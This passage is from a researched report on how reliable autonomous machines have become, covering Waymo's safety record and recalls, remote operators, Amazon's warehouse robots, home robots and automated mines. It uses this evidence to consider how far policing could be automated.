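The formula gives only an average, so it doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or together. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so one flaw can make many of them fail at once (a correlated failure).

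### Waymo's safety record

The best evidence that Waymo's cars now handle most situations they encounter is the company's published comparison with human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For its own cars, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it uses police crash records from the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

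| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody is killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Somebody is injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. The reduction varied widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of all their injury crashes.

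Waymo wrote the comparison itself, but its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, and outsiders can check the crash counts against the federal reports. The figures for human drivers are less certain because police never hear about many minor crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

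The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers alone. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo also does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

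Many of Waymo's miles are driven with nobody aboard, so there are fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags open whether or not the car has a passenger, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer for minor crashes. For the worst crashes, Waymo's 95% reduction is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be as low as 85%, which is still very large.

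Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the five areas has much snow. The comparison therefore supports claims only about mapped streets in warm cities, while most of the delay relative to the forecasts was in driving elsewhere.

Outside researchers have found a smaller benefit. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin it had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two sets of figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so both may be right.

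### Flooded roads, closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's injury rates show little about the rarest situations, because a car can make an alarming mistake without hurting anybody. Four recalls from 2026 show more. In this industry, a recall usually means that the company reports a defect to the regulator and changes the software or the rules about where the cars may drive, without bringing the cars back to a garage.

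On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but then wrongly drove on. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. When it filed the report in May, it was still working on a permanent fix.

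Freeway construction was harder to fix. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported in June. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software meant to recognise these zones and stay out of them, and it returned to freeways at the end of July.

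The problem came back, and in November Waymo issued another recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide, so for now the remedy is again to avoid the situation.

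The other November recall concerned how the cars responded to police officers directing traffic. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese article on the regulator's notice, reports that the cars stopped when an officer signalled but might not stay stopped. Waymo had fixed this in a software update on 17 September, before it filed the recall.

Patel had used almost this situation to argue against Karpathy's pessimism. He suggested that much of the decade had gone into basic perception and common sense, which general AI models now have from the start. A car with such a model, he argued, would understand somebody waving traffic down a road without special training. Putting AI into a new kind of work might then be more like opening a taxi service in another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was not fully persuaded, because the models still had many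 gaps.

Eleven months after that conversation, Waymo was still correcting how its cars respond to an officer's hand signals. This supports Karpathy only to a limited extent, because the recall concerned one company's driving software and general models have improved a great deal since 2025. If Patel is right, a new kind of robot could reach its first nines of reliability much faster than driverless cars did, but its developers would still need a long record to show that it had reached the last ones.

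## Human operators behind robots called autonomous

Remote operators let companies start driverless car services years before the software could handle every rare situation alone. When a car's software cannot determine what to do, it can request help from a person in an operations centre, who may be on another continent. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how autonomous the cars are. For robot police, the number of operators per machine matters because it limits how many human enforcers the machines could replace.

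### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

In remote monitoring, a person watches a machine's camera feeds or status but gives no instructions. In remote assistance, the person also gives advice, and in remote driving, the person takes over the controls.

Some companies rule out remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, told US senator Edward Markey that nobody at Aurora can steer, brake or accelerate its driverless trucks from a distance. Zoox staff monitor the fleet, but they only advise a car that requests help.

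One reason to avoid remote driving is latency, the time information takes to travel between the machine and the person. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 44 feet a second. If the video takes a quarter second to reach a remote driver and the command takes as long to come back, the car travels 22 feet before it responds, even if the driver reacts instantly. Advice from a remote person can safely be a few seconds old if the car checks it against what its own sensors detect.

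Tesla does allow remote driving, which its letter to Markey describes as a last resort. According to the letter, an operator can begin only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the software limits the car to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, the car travels about 7 feet during the same half-second delay. Waymo has a tool that lets an operator move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but in February 2026 it said nobody had used it outside training.

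### One request, from question to answer

Motional, a robotaxi company controlled by Hyundai, gave Markey an example. A car arrives at a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, detects its own uncertainty, and stops. It sends an operator information about the scene and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again and proceeds only if it can do so safely. If the operator can't solve the problem, the car stays put and Motional may send somebody.

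Waymo says in its letter that a car may send a question to a human operator even when it could confidently proceed, and that it keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. Software passes the question to an available operator qualified for that type of request. Some operators only check whether a car is clean, while others suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange takes seconds on average, and the operator's next request may come from a different car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an operator answers.

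A separate team in the United States handles emergencies. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, an operator in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

### What seven companies told a senator

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026, and his office published its findings in March. *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to disclose how often operators help their cars.

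Waymo kept the number of requests confidential, arguing reasonably that the raw number is not material because so many requests never need an answer. Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led a human to change the car's driving plan, and Waymo kept that confidential too, saying competitors could learn from it. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in 2026, which doesn't show whether the total rose or fell.

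| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Where the operators work | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from the United States, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
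| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States | No |

Waymo was the only company with operators abroad. It had about 70 operators on duty at any time, and about half of its operators were in the Philippines and held Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because those operators may not know American road rules and because their connection is slower.

The objection about licences seems stronger than the one about delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but concedes that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the operator takes several seconds to answer.

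### A wrong answer about a school bus

Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of a case described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally, and nobody was hurt.

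The companies' assurance may be true of some advice. If an operator suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. In Austin, the car needed help with the fact that the operator got wrong, so it had much less basis for rejecting the answer. A rule that kept the car stopped whenever it detected a possible active school bus might have worked better.

Markey's office asked whether the operator lacked an American licence or saw outdated images. The first seems unlikely because the operator worked in Michigan, and the second because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed. A human mistake would explain why the car passed the bus, though the NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

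Waymo's software also made this error without human help. The company finished installing a fix in November 2025, but most of the recorded violations came later, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In November 2026, the federal regulator began examining whether the fix was adequate for 2,895 cars. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

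### How many operators a fleet needs

The number of operators depends on how much help the machines need and how much idle time the company allows:

operators on duty = machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request ÷ share of time operators are busy

Suppose 1,000 robots each send two requests an hour, and each request takes an operator three minutes, or 0.05 hours. The fleet then needs 1,000 × 2 × 0.05 = 100 hours of operator time every hour. A hundred operators could handle this only if they never paused and each request arrived just as an operator became free. If operators are busy half the time, the company needs 200.

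Waymo did not disclose how many requests it gets or how long they take, but its staffing limits the total time operators can spend on them. Seventy operators can work at most 70 × 60 = 4,200 minutes an hour, which is 1.4 minutes per hour for each of about 3,000 cars. If the operators are busy half the time, the figure is 0.7 minutes.

Cars on the road may get more help than that, since others are parked or charging. Measuring help per mile avoids this problem. Seventy operators on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week, so they could receive at most 11 seconds of help per mile. If Waymo gave Markey accurate figures, its operators cannot be secretly driving the fleet.

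The ceiling still allows frequent requests. If each request took 15 seconds and operators were busy half the time, they could answer one from every car about every three miles, far more often than Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance in California.

The formula covers only remote assistance. Waymo also employs or contracts mechanics, cleaners, electricians and people who retrieve stranded cars.

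### The San Francisco power cut

Operators have enough idle time to absorb ordinary fluctuations in requests. If requests arrive independently and keep 35 of 70 operators busy on average, the number busy at any moment typically varies by about six, the square root of 35. The chance that all 70 would be busy is less than one in a million. This calculation no longer applies when a single event makes many cars send requests at once.

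On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution early on, when it had fewer cars. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog.

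According to its filing with California's transport regulator, Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals around noon and had few problems for hours (Waymo, 2026). Requests to operators surged at about 5 p.m., and they took longer to answer while some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Traffic and other ordinary causes account for some of these stops, and more than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

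If all 829 cars had requested help in the same minute and each request took 30 seconds to answer, 70 operators could have answered 140 a minute by ignoring every other city. The last car would have waited about six minutes, and it might then have needed help again at the next dark signal. Waiting cars can also block others. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so operators might have needed to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if operators handle each request separately.

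The delays affected emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension did not clear its cars from the streets.

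Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The two are hard to separate, because the cautious software generated the requests that staff could not handle. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges and a way to tell cars that an area has lost power, so they send fewer requests. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its operators are overloaded, which reduces the number of machines in the formula.

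Neither remedy would suit police robots. They would probably need the most help during an uprising, when a government could not withdraw them, so it would need enough operators to meet peak demand. Waymo's staffing for peak demand remains unknown. At a hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption but declined to give its ratio of operators to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency.

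Waymo's cars had another shared problem after the power cut, when they worsened large traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. Later that month, local congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill on how robotaxi companies must deal with emergency crews, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

### Disputes over hidden operators

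In November 2023, shortly after California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 workers per car, and that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Many readers concluded that Cruise had more remote drivers than cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and that many requests resolved themselves before anybody looked at them. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote operator for every 15 to 20 cars.

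These figures are consistent, since 15 cars that need help 2% of the time would keep one operator busy 30% of the time, and 20 cars at 4% would keep one busy 80% of the time. The figure of 1.5 workers covered operations staff in general, and Cruise did not publish a breakdown by role. Cruise's range of 2 to 4% of the time is 1.2 to 2.4 minutes an hour, which is similar to Waymo's ceiling.

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to bill customers, who leave the shop without paying at a till. In April 2024, The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on the system, and that human reviewers had checked about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon called this inaccurate and said that the workers mainly labelled video to train the software and checked only a small minority of visits, but it did not give a percentage. Reviewers could check a sale after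 the customer had left, so a backlog would delay the receipt without blocking the shop, whereas a police robot facing a crowd could not wait that long for human review.

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Elon Musk did not tell the audience that people were helping to control them. Some guests worked it out, and one filmed a conversation in which the voice coming from a robot admitted to human assistance. Bloomberg then reported that the robots walked using AI, while staff controlled some of their other actions remotely. Tesla did not publish a list of the remotely controlled actions. A week later, it released a video of an Optimus finding its own way around a building, but the video did not show how much the robots had done on their own at the event.

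1X was more open about NEO, a $20,000 home robot that it opened for preorder in October 2025. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it, a person wearing a virtual reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said customers would have to let operators see into their homes for chores the robot had not learned, because the company needed the data to improve it. Owners would approve the sessions and could put rooms off limits. Børnich expected NEO to do most chores on its own in 2026, though not always well. 1X did not say how many hours of human control each customer would need.

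A robot under continuous remote control needs an operator the whole time it works. If each household wants two hours of chores a day, one operator could serve four homes in an eight-hour shift, but a hundred police robots controlled this way at one demonstration would need a hundred operators at once.

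## Warehouse and household robots

Household chores consist largely of picking things up, which driverless cars never have to do. This is the main reason home robots such as NEO still need remote operators. Handling objects has proved much harder for robots than moving around, and warehouses provide the clearest record of the difference, because Amazon has tried to automate both in the same buildings.

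### Why handling objects differs from driving

A driver tries not to touch anything, so a car can do nearly all its work with sensors that measure from a distance. A robot hand has to touch things, and what happens next depends on weight, friction and stiffness, which a camera does not measure. Suppose two fingers lift an object of mass m. Each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg ÷ 2μ

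where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and μ is the friction between the finger and the surface. For a half-kilogram bottle with μ at 0.5, that is 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is greasy and μ falls to 0.2, it is 12.3 newtons. The two bottles may look identical in a picture, and a robot that always presses hard to be safe will crush a paper cup.

People solve this problem by feel. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she needed about four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel the forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Most industrial robots have nothing like this. Aaron Parness, a director at Amazon, calls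 the typical robot "numb and dumb" because when it hits something unexpected, it either makes an emergency stop or smashes through.

Stopping when something goes wrong is also less safe for a household robot than for a car. A car can usually wait at the kerb, but a robot that freezes while lifting a person out of a bath puts that person at risk.

Robot hands also have much less training data than driverless cars. A car can record everything the driver does with the steering wheel and pedals, but a video of somebody buttoning a shirt doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed. Brooks points out that engineers spent a century learning to record and transmit sound and images, and nobody has built comparable technology for touch.

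In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years and so feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. If the paradox holds for policing, a government could automate the work of deciding which flat to search well before it could automate the search itself.

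### Amazon moved the shelves first

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made low robots that drive under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. Workers had previously walked to the shelves. The robots follow a grid of markers on the floor and lift one standard kind of shelf unit. Workers still picked the items off the shelves, so Kiva's engineers didn't have to build a robot that could grasp a book or a bottle of shampoo.

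Amazon's robots spread quickly. A newer model called Hercules reached six European sites within three months in 2017, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). By June 2025 Amazon had deployed a million robots in more than 300 facilities, according to BTW Media. But Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, said in October 2026 that most of the fleet moves things around, and that Amazon had only thousands of arms that can grasp goods or parcels. Even 9,000 arms would be less than 1% of a million robots.

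Amazon had been trying to automate picking for most of that time. In 2015 it held the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in which a robot had 20 minutes to take 12 listed products from a shelf without human help. The organisers chose 25 products and showed them to the teams beforehand. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 26 teams picked 36 correct items between them, 12% of the 312 they could have picked. About half of the teams scored nothing. The glue bottle was the easiest product, mostly because it stood upright and usually alone. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made it much harder for the robots to recognise.

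| Robot and date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2015 challenge | Pick 12 products from a known set of 25 | 10 picked |
| Winner of the 2016 challenge | The same task with more cluttered shelves | 9 picked |
| Amazon's Vulcan, early 2025 | Pick customers' orders from fabric shelves | 4,690 of 5,157 attempts succeeded (90.9%) |
| Amazon's Vulcan, early 2025 | Put new stock onto fabric shelves | 85,859 of 100,000 attempts succeeded (85.9%) |

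The 2016 figure comes from *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016), and Vulcan's picking figure comes from Huxiu. The percentages have barely changed in ten years (the 2015 winner reached 83%), but the task has become far harder. Vulcan works in warehouses that each hold more than a million different products, some of which it may never have encountered.

### What Vulcan can and cannot do

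*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes how the stocking version works. A person first checks each item for damage, rejects unsuitable ones such as liquids, and places the rest on a conveyor. Cameras photograph the shelves, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment by pushing the contents aside. The software then matches one of up to 32 waiting items to a compartment. One machine pulls back the elastic bands that keep goods from falling out, while an arm slides a thin metal plank into the compartment and pushes the contents over. The arm then feeds in the new item with small conveyor belts built into its two fingers. The robot uses force sensors to check whether the space is really there.

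The robot succeeded 91% of the time when it only had to put an item into free space or stack it, but 67% when it had to push other things aside first. Most failures were harmless, since the arm kept hold of the item and could try again elsewhere, but 4.8% of attempts caused a problem that a person should fix. The robot dropped 3,767 items and damaged 244 things.

Amazon's workers do this task more than 14 billion times a year. If the robots took over 80% of it, the share of items Amazon designed them for, and did no better than in this trial, they would damage about 27 million items a year and drop more than 400 million.

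The robots are nearly as fast as people. On the same floor in March 2025, each person stowed 243 items an hour and each robot stowed 224. One person can supply three robots, so an hour of that person's work puts up to 672 items on shelves, almost three times as many as stowing by hand. This figure doesn't count the people who repair the robots and pick up what they drop. Hudson and colleagues found that people slow down when an item is large, when they crouch for the lower compartments, and when they need a step ladder for the top ones. Amazon has the robots concentrate on the overhead shelves, mainly for the safety of the people working alongside them.

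According to Huxiu, Vulcan's software found no way to pick about 19% of the requested items and passed them to people without an attempt. If the 5,157 attempts covered the other 81%, the robot completed about 73% of all requests. A shelf unit with an item the robot can't reach may have to make another trip to a human picker.

### Forecasts for the warehouse and the people still in it

In April 2019 Scott Anderson, who ran robotics for Amazon's warehouses, told reporters that the technology was at least ten years from fully automating a single order. He was trying to correct the impression that the warehouses would soon have no workers (Bose 2019, *Amazon dismisses idea automation will eliminate all its warehouse jobs soon*). The forecast still looks good after seven and a half years, but like most of Brooks's predictions, it gives only an earliest date.

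Amazon's more optimistic announcements have a mixed record. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) now carries a note that Amazon had stopped using the system by 25 February 2026. But Amazon plans to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

People still do most of the handling. FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* reports that Amazon had 1.56 million employees in early 2025, 3% more than a year earlier. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that it still had over 1.5 million in October 2026. These totals include office staff and others who don't work in warehouses.

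The average number of workers per site, however, has fallen to about 670, the lowest in at least 16 years, according to GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal. Packages shipped per employee rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 a year over a decade. Robots can't account for all of that increase, because Amazon also took over much of its own delivery in those years. Fortune (2025) describes Amazon's internal plans, first reported by the New York Times, to automate about 75% of operations and avoid some 600,000 future hires. Amazon said the plans reflected the view of one team.

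Amazon's warehouses therefore resemble the outcome Joh predicted for the police, in which each unit of work takes fewer people but every site still has some. Amazon reduced the labor it needs mostly with robots that can't pick up items.

### A robot in every home

In "A Robot in Every Home" (Scientific American, January 2007), Bill Gates compared robotics to the computer industry of the mid-1970s, when he co-founded Microsoft, and expected robots to become a normal part of daily life. He wrote that nobody could be certain when, or even whether, the industry would take off. But he reported that the South Korean government hoped to have a robot in every home there by 2013. This has not happened, even if robot vacuums count, so the goal's delay ratio is already about 2.8.

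The robot vacuum is the one household robot that arrived in large numbers. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and sold tens of millions. Like Kiva's machines, the Roomba avoids manipulation, since it rolls over dirt and sucks it up. If it misses a patch, it can clean it the next day.

iRobot did less well than its robot vacuums. Amazon agreed to buy the company for about $1.7 billion in 2022 but gave up in January 2024, after European regulators objected. Cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese, took iRobot's customers, and in December 2025 it filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that made its vacuums. This commercial failure is little evidence about when a technology arrives, because people could still buy robot vacuums from a dozen other companies.

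Robots that do more than clean floors have progressed slowly, and more slowly than Brooks expected, although he was too pessimistic about robotaxis. In 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and that no affordable one would be on sale before 2035. In January 2026 he wrote that nobody had yet shown a home robot that could cope with clutter and even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children. He had also hoped to see a robot carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door by about 2025, but he found no demonstration and now expects no such service this decade.

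According to Brooks, at the end of 2025 all the companies developing humanoid robots planned for people to control the robots remotely in customers' homes. He also described batteries that lasted minutes, robots that couldn't get up after a fall, and grasping that was too slow to be useful. Some of these problems may be easy to fix, but better batteries would not enable a robot to unbutton a shirt.

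### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Engineers used to write separate rules for each object a robot had to handle, but many now train a neural network instead. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the network learns to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers call these networks vision-language-action models.

The American company Physical Intelligence trained one of these, called π0.5, partly on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled two-armed robots working in about 100 homes. It then tested π0.5 on robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket, and work through a kitchen or bedroom for several minutes at a time. This was a real advance over robots that work only in the room where they trained. The company said it aimed to make familiar skills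 work in new places, not to achieve great dexterity, and the robots still made frequent mistakes.

Scores are low on harder tests. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge scored 26% on 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation, including credit for partly finished tasks.

Clutter causes much of the trouble. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested several of these models at picking up a particular object. Success fell by over half when five or more other objects were close by, compared with none, mainly because the robots reached for the wrong object, a failure of perception rather than grasping.

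Robots still make errors in familiar surroundings. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot that had to take 30 randomly piled bags out of a bin one at a time and pack each into a box, with a minute for each. People do this kind of job without thinking, and the developers had collected training data specifically for it. The robot's most common failures were grabbing several bags at once, leaving a bag sticking out of the box, and leaving a bag's contents on top of the product.

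### Brooks's prediction for 2036 and the replies

In March 2025, Brooks wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also predicted that walking humanoids would remain too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems for them.

Brooks's argument about hands is mostly about data. Figure, a humanoid robot company, plans to train its robots on videos filmed from a person's point of view, and Tesla has had workers wear cameras on helmets and backpacks while they do chores. Neither kind of recording includes touch or force, and Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they are wrong to train robots to respond directly to each sensation, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

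Figure replies that a humanoid robot sees from about the same height as a person and has similar joints, so what people do in ordinary videos should transfer to it directly. A more general argument for the companies is that networks trained on huge amounts of data have beaten hand-built methods at recognising speech, labelling images and producing language, often to the surprise of experts. Brooks accepts this but says that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using knowledge of human hearing, sight or language. Nobody yet knows what form would suit data about touch.

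This seems a good reason to doubt that video alone will be enough, but a weaker reason to doubt that anybody will succeed by 2036, because builders can add touch. Vulcan already uses force sensors for paid work, and Brooks himself describes an MIT group that records touch from a robot hand fixed to a person's glove. Brooks also has a stake in the argument, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors who expect humanoids to take over soon have asked him why the company bothers.

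Some humanoid builders agree with Brooks about today's humanoids. He quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, head of Weave Robotics, compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. The comparison leaves some room for optimism, because the iPhone came out 14 years after the Newton.

Brooks expects robot dexterity to improve a good deal by 2036 but still be "pathetic", a prediction that will be hard to judge because the word has no measure. He thinks the gains will come from special grippers built for one kind of job. Amazon stocks shelves with robots that lack human-like hands, and a government would not need such hands for policing if a clamp or net did the job.

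### Searching, handcuffing and carrying people

Searching a home is the coercive task closest to Amazon's problem. Suppose a flat has 40 drawers, boxes and bags to open, and a robot handles each one correctly 90.9% of the time, as Vulcan does with the items it attempts. Its chance of handling all 40 without a failure is about 2%. With a 99.9% success rate, the chance would be 96%. The robot could retry, or call a person for the ones it can't open, so failures would slow a search more than prevent it. Frisking somebody is harder, because an officer finds a phone or a knife by feeling it through cloth, and a camera can't replace that.

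To handcuff someone, a robot would have to catch a moving wrist, hold it firmly enough that the person can't pull free, and close the cuff with its other hand. The goods in Amazon's warehouses don't resist being held, and they stay still unless something pushes them.

The civilian work closest to carrying a person is care of the elderly. Brooks says no robot today has the force sensing and control to help someone safely in and out of bed or on and off a toilet, although a few laboratories have shown robots that do one such task. Many companies now build light humanoids because a heavy one does more harm when it falls, but the light ones are too weak to support an adult. A robot carrying a demonstrator would also have to handle someone who may go limp or kick, whereas patients usually cooperate.

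A government that doesn't mind injuring people could accept a heavy, clumsy machine for holding and dragging them, but that wouldn't make the machine any better at finding a hidden phone. The government might do what Amazon did, and use robots to bring the work to a small number of people. Machines could surround a building and drive the prisoners away, while a few officers did the searching and handcuffing.

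## Mines, ports and depots

An owner can change the place where a robot works so that little unexpected happens there, instead of building a robot that can handle anything. Amazon did this on the warehouse floors it closes to people. Mining companies and ports have done it with much heavier vehicles, some of which were doing paid work years before Waymo carried passengers without a driver.

Mines and container terminals are bounded sites, meaning places whose owners control who enters, what moves and how the ground is laid out. This control can greatly shorten the long tail of odd situations. In the imaginary city with 1,000 kinds of odd situation, the cars had to drive 2.3 million miles to meet 90% of them. If a fence and some rules keep 900 of those kinds off a site, its machines start with only 100 left to meet, the same number the cars had left after 2.3 million miles.

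### What the owner controls

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) sets out what a mine should arrange for driverless machines. The table lists its main controls and the kinds of surprise each one removes.

| Control | What the mine does | What the truck rarely has to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Puts barriers and signs around the zone and limits who may go in | Pedestrians, cyclists, lost drivers |
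| Maps | Surveys the pit and updates the plan when the pit changes | Junctions it does not know about |
| Roads | Builds them to the truck maker's requirements for surface and gradient | Potholes, tight bends, steep slopes |
| Speed | Sets it to suit the route | Obstacles too close to stop for |
| Radio | Covers the zone and monitors the signal | Losing contact with the control room |
| Other vehicles | Tracks them or gives them separate roads | Drivers whose next move it has to guess |
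| Weather | Stops work when conditions are bad | Storms |

Control over the other vehicles on site probably helps most. A Waymo car has to work out from its own sensors what every other driver is doing. At Rio Tinto's mines in Australia, the system sends each truck the position, speed and direction of all vehicles in the pit, including those with drivers, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto prepares mine for driverless trucks*.

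Preparing a mine for driverless trucks takes a lot of work. Before the mining company Freeport-McMoRan converted its copper mine at Bagdad, Arizona, it built a command centre and two tunnels so that light vehicles could avoid the driverless zone (Freeport-McMoRan, *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project*, 2025). It also widened roads (Pitts, 2026) and trained staff in a simulator to drive a pickup among the trucks.

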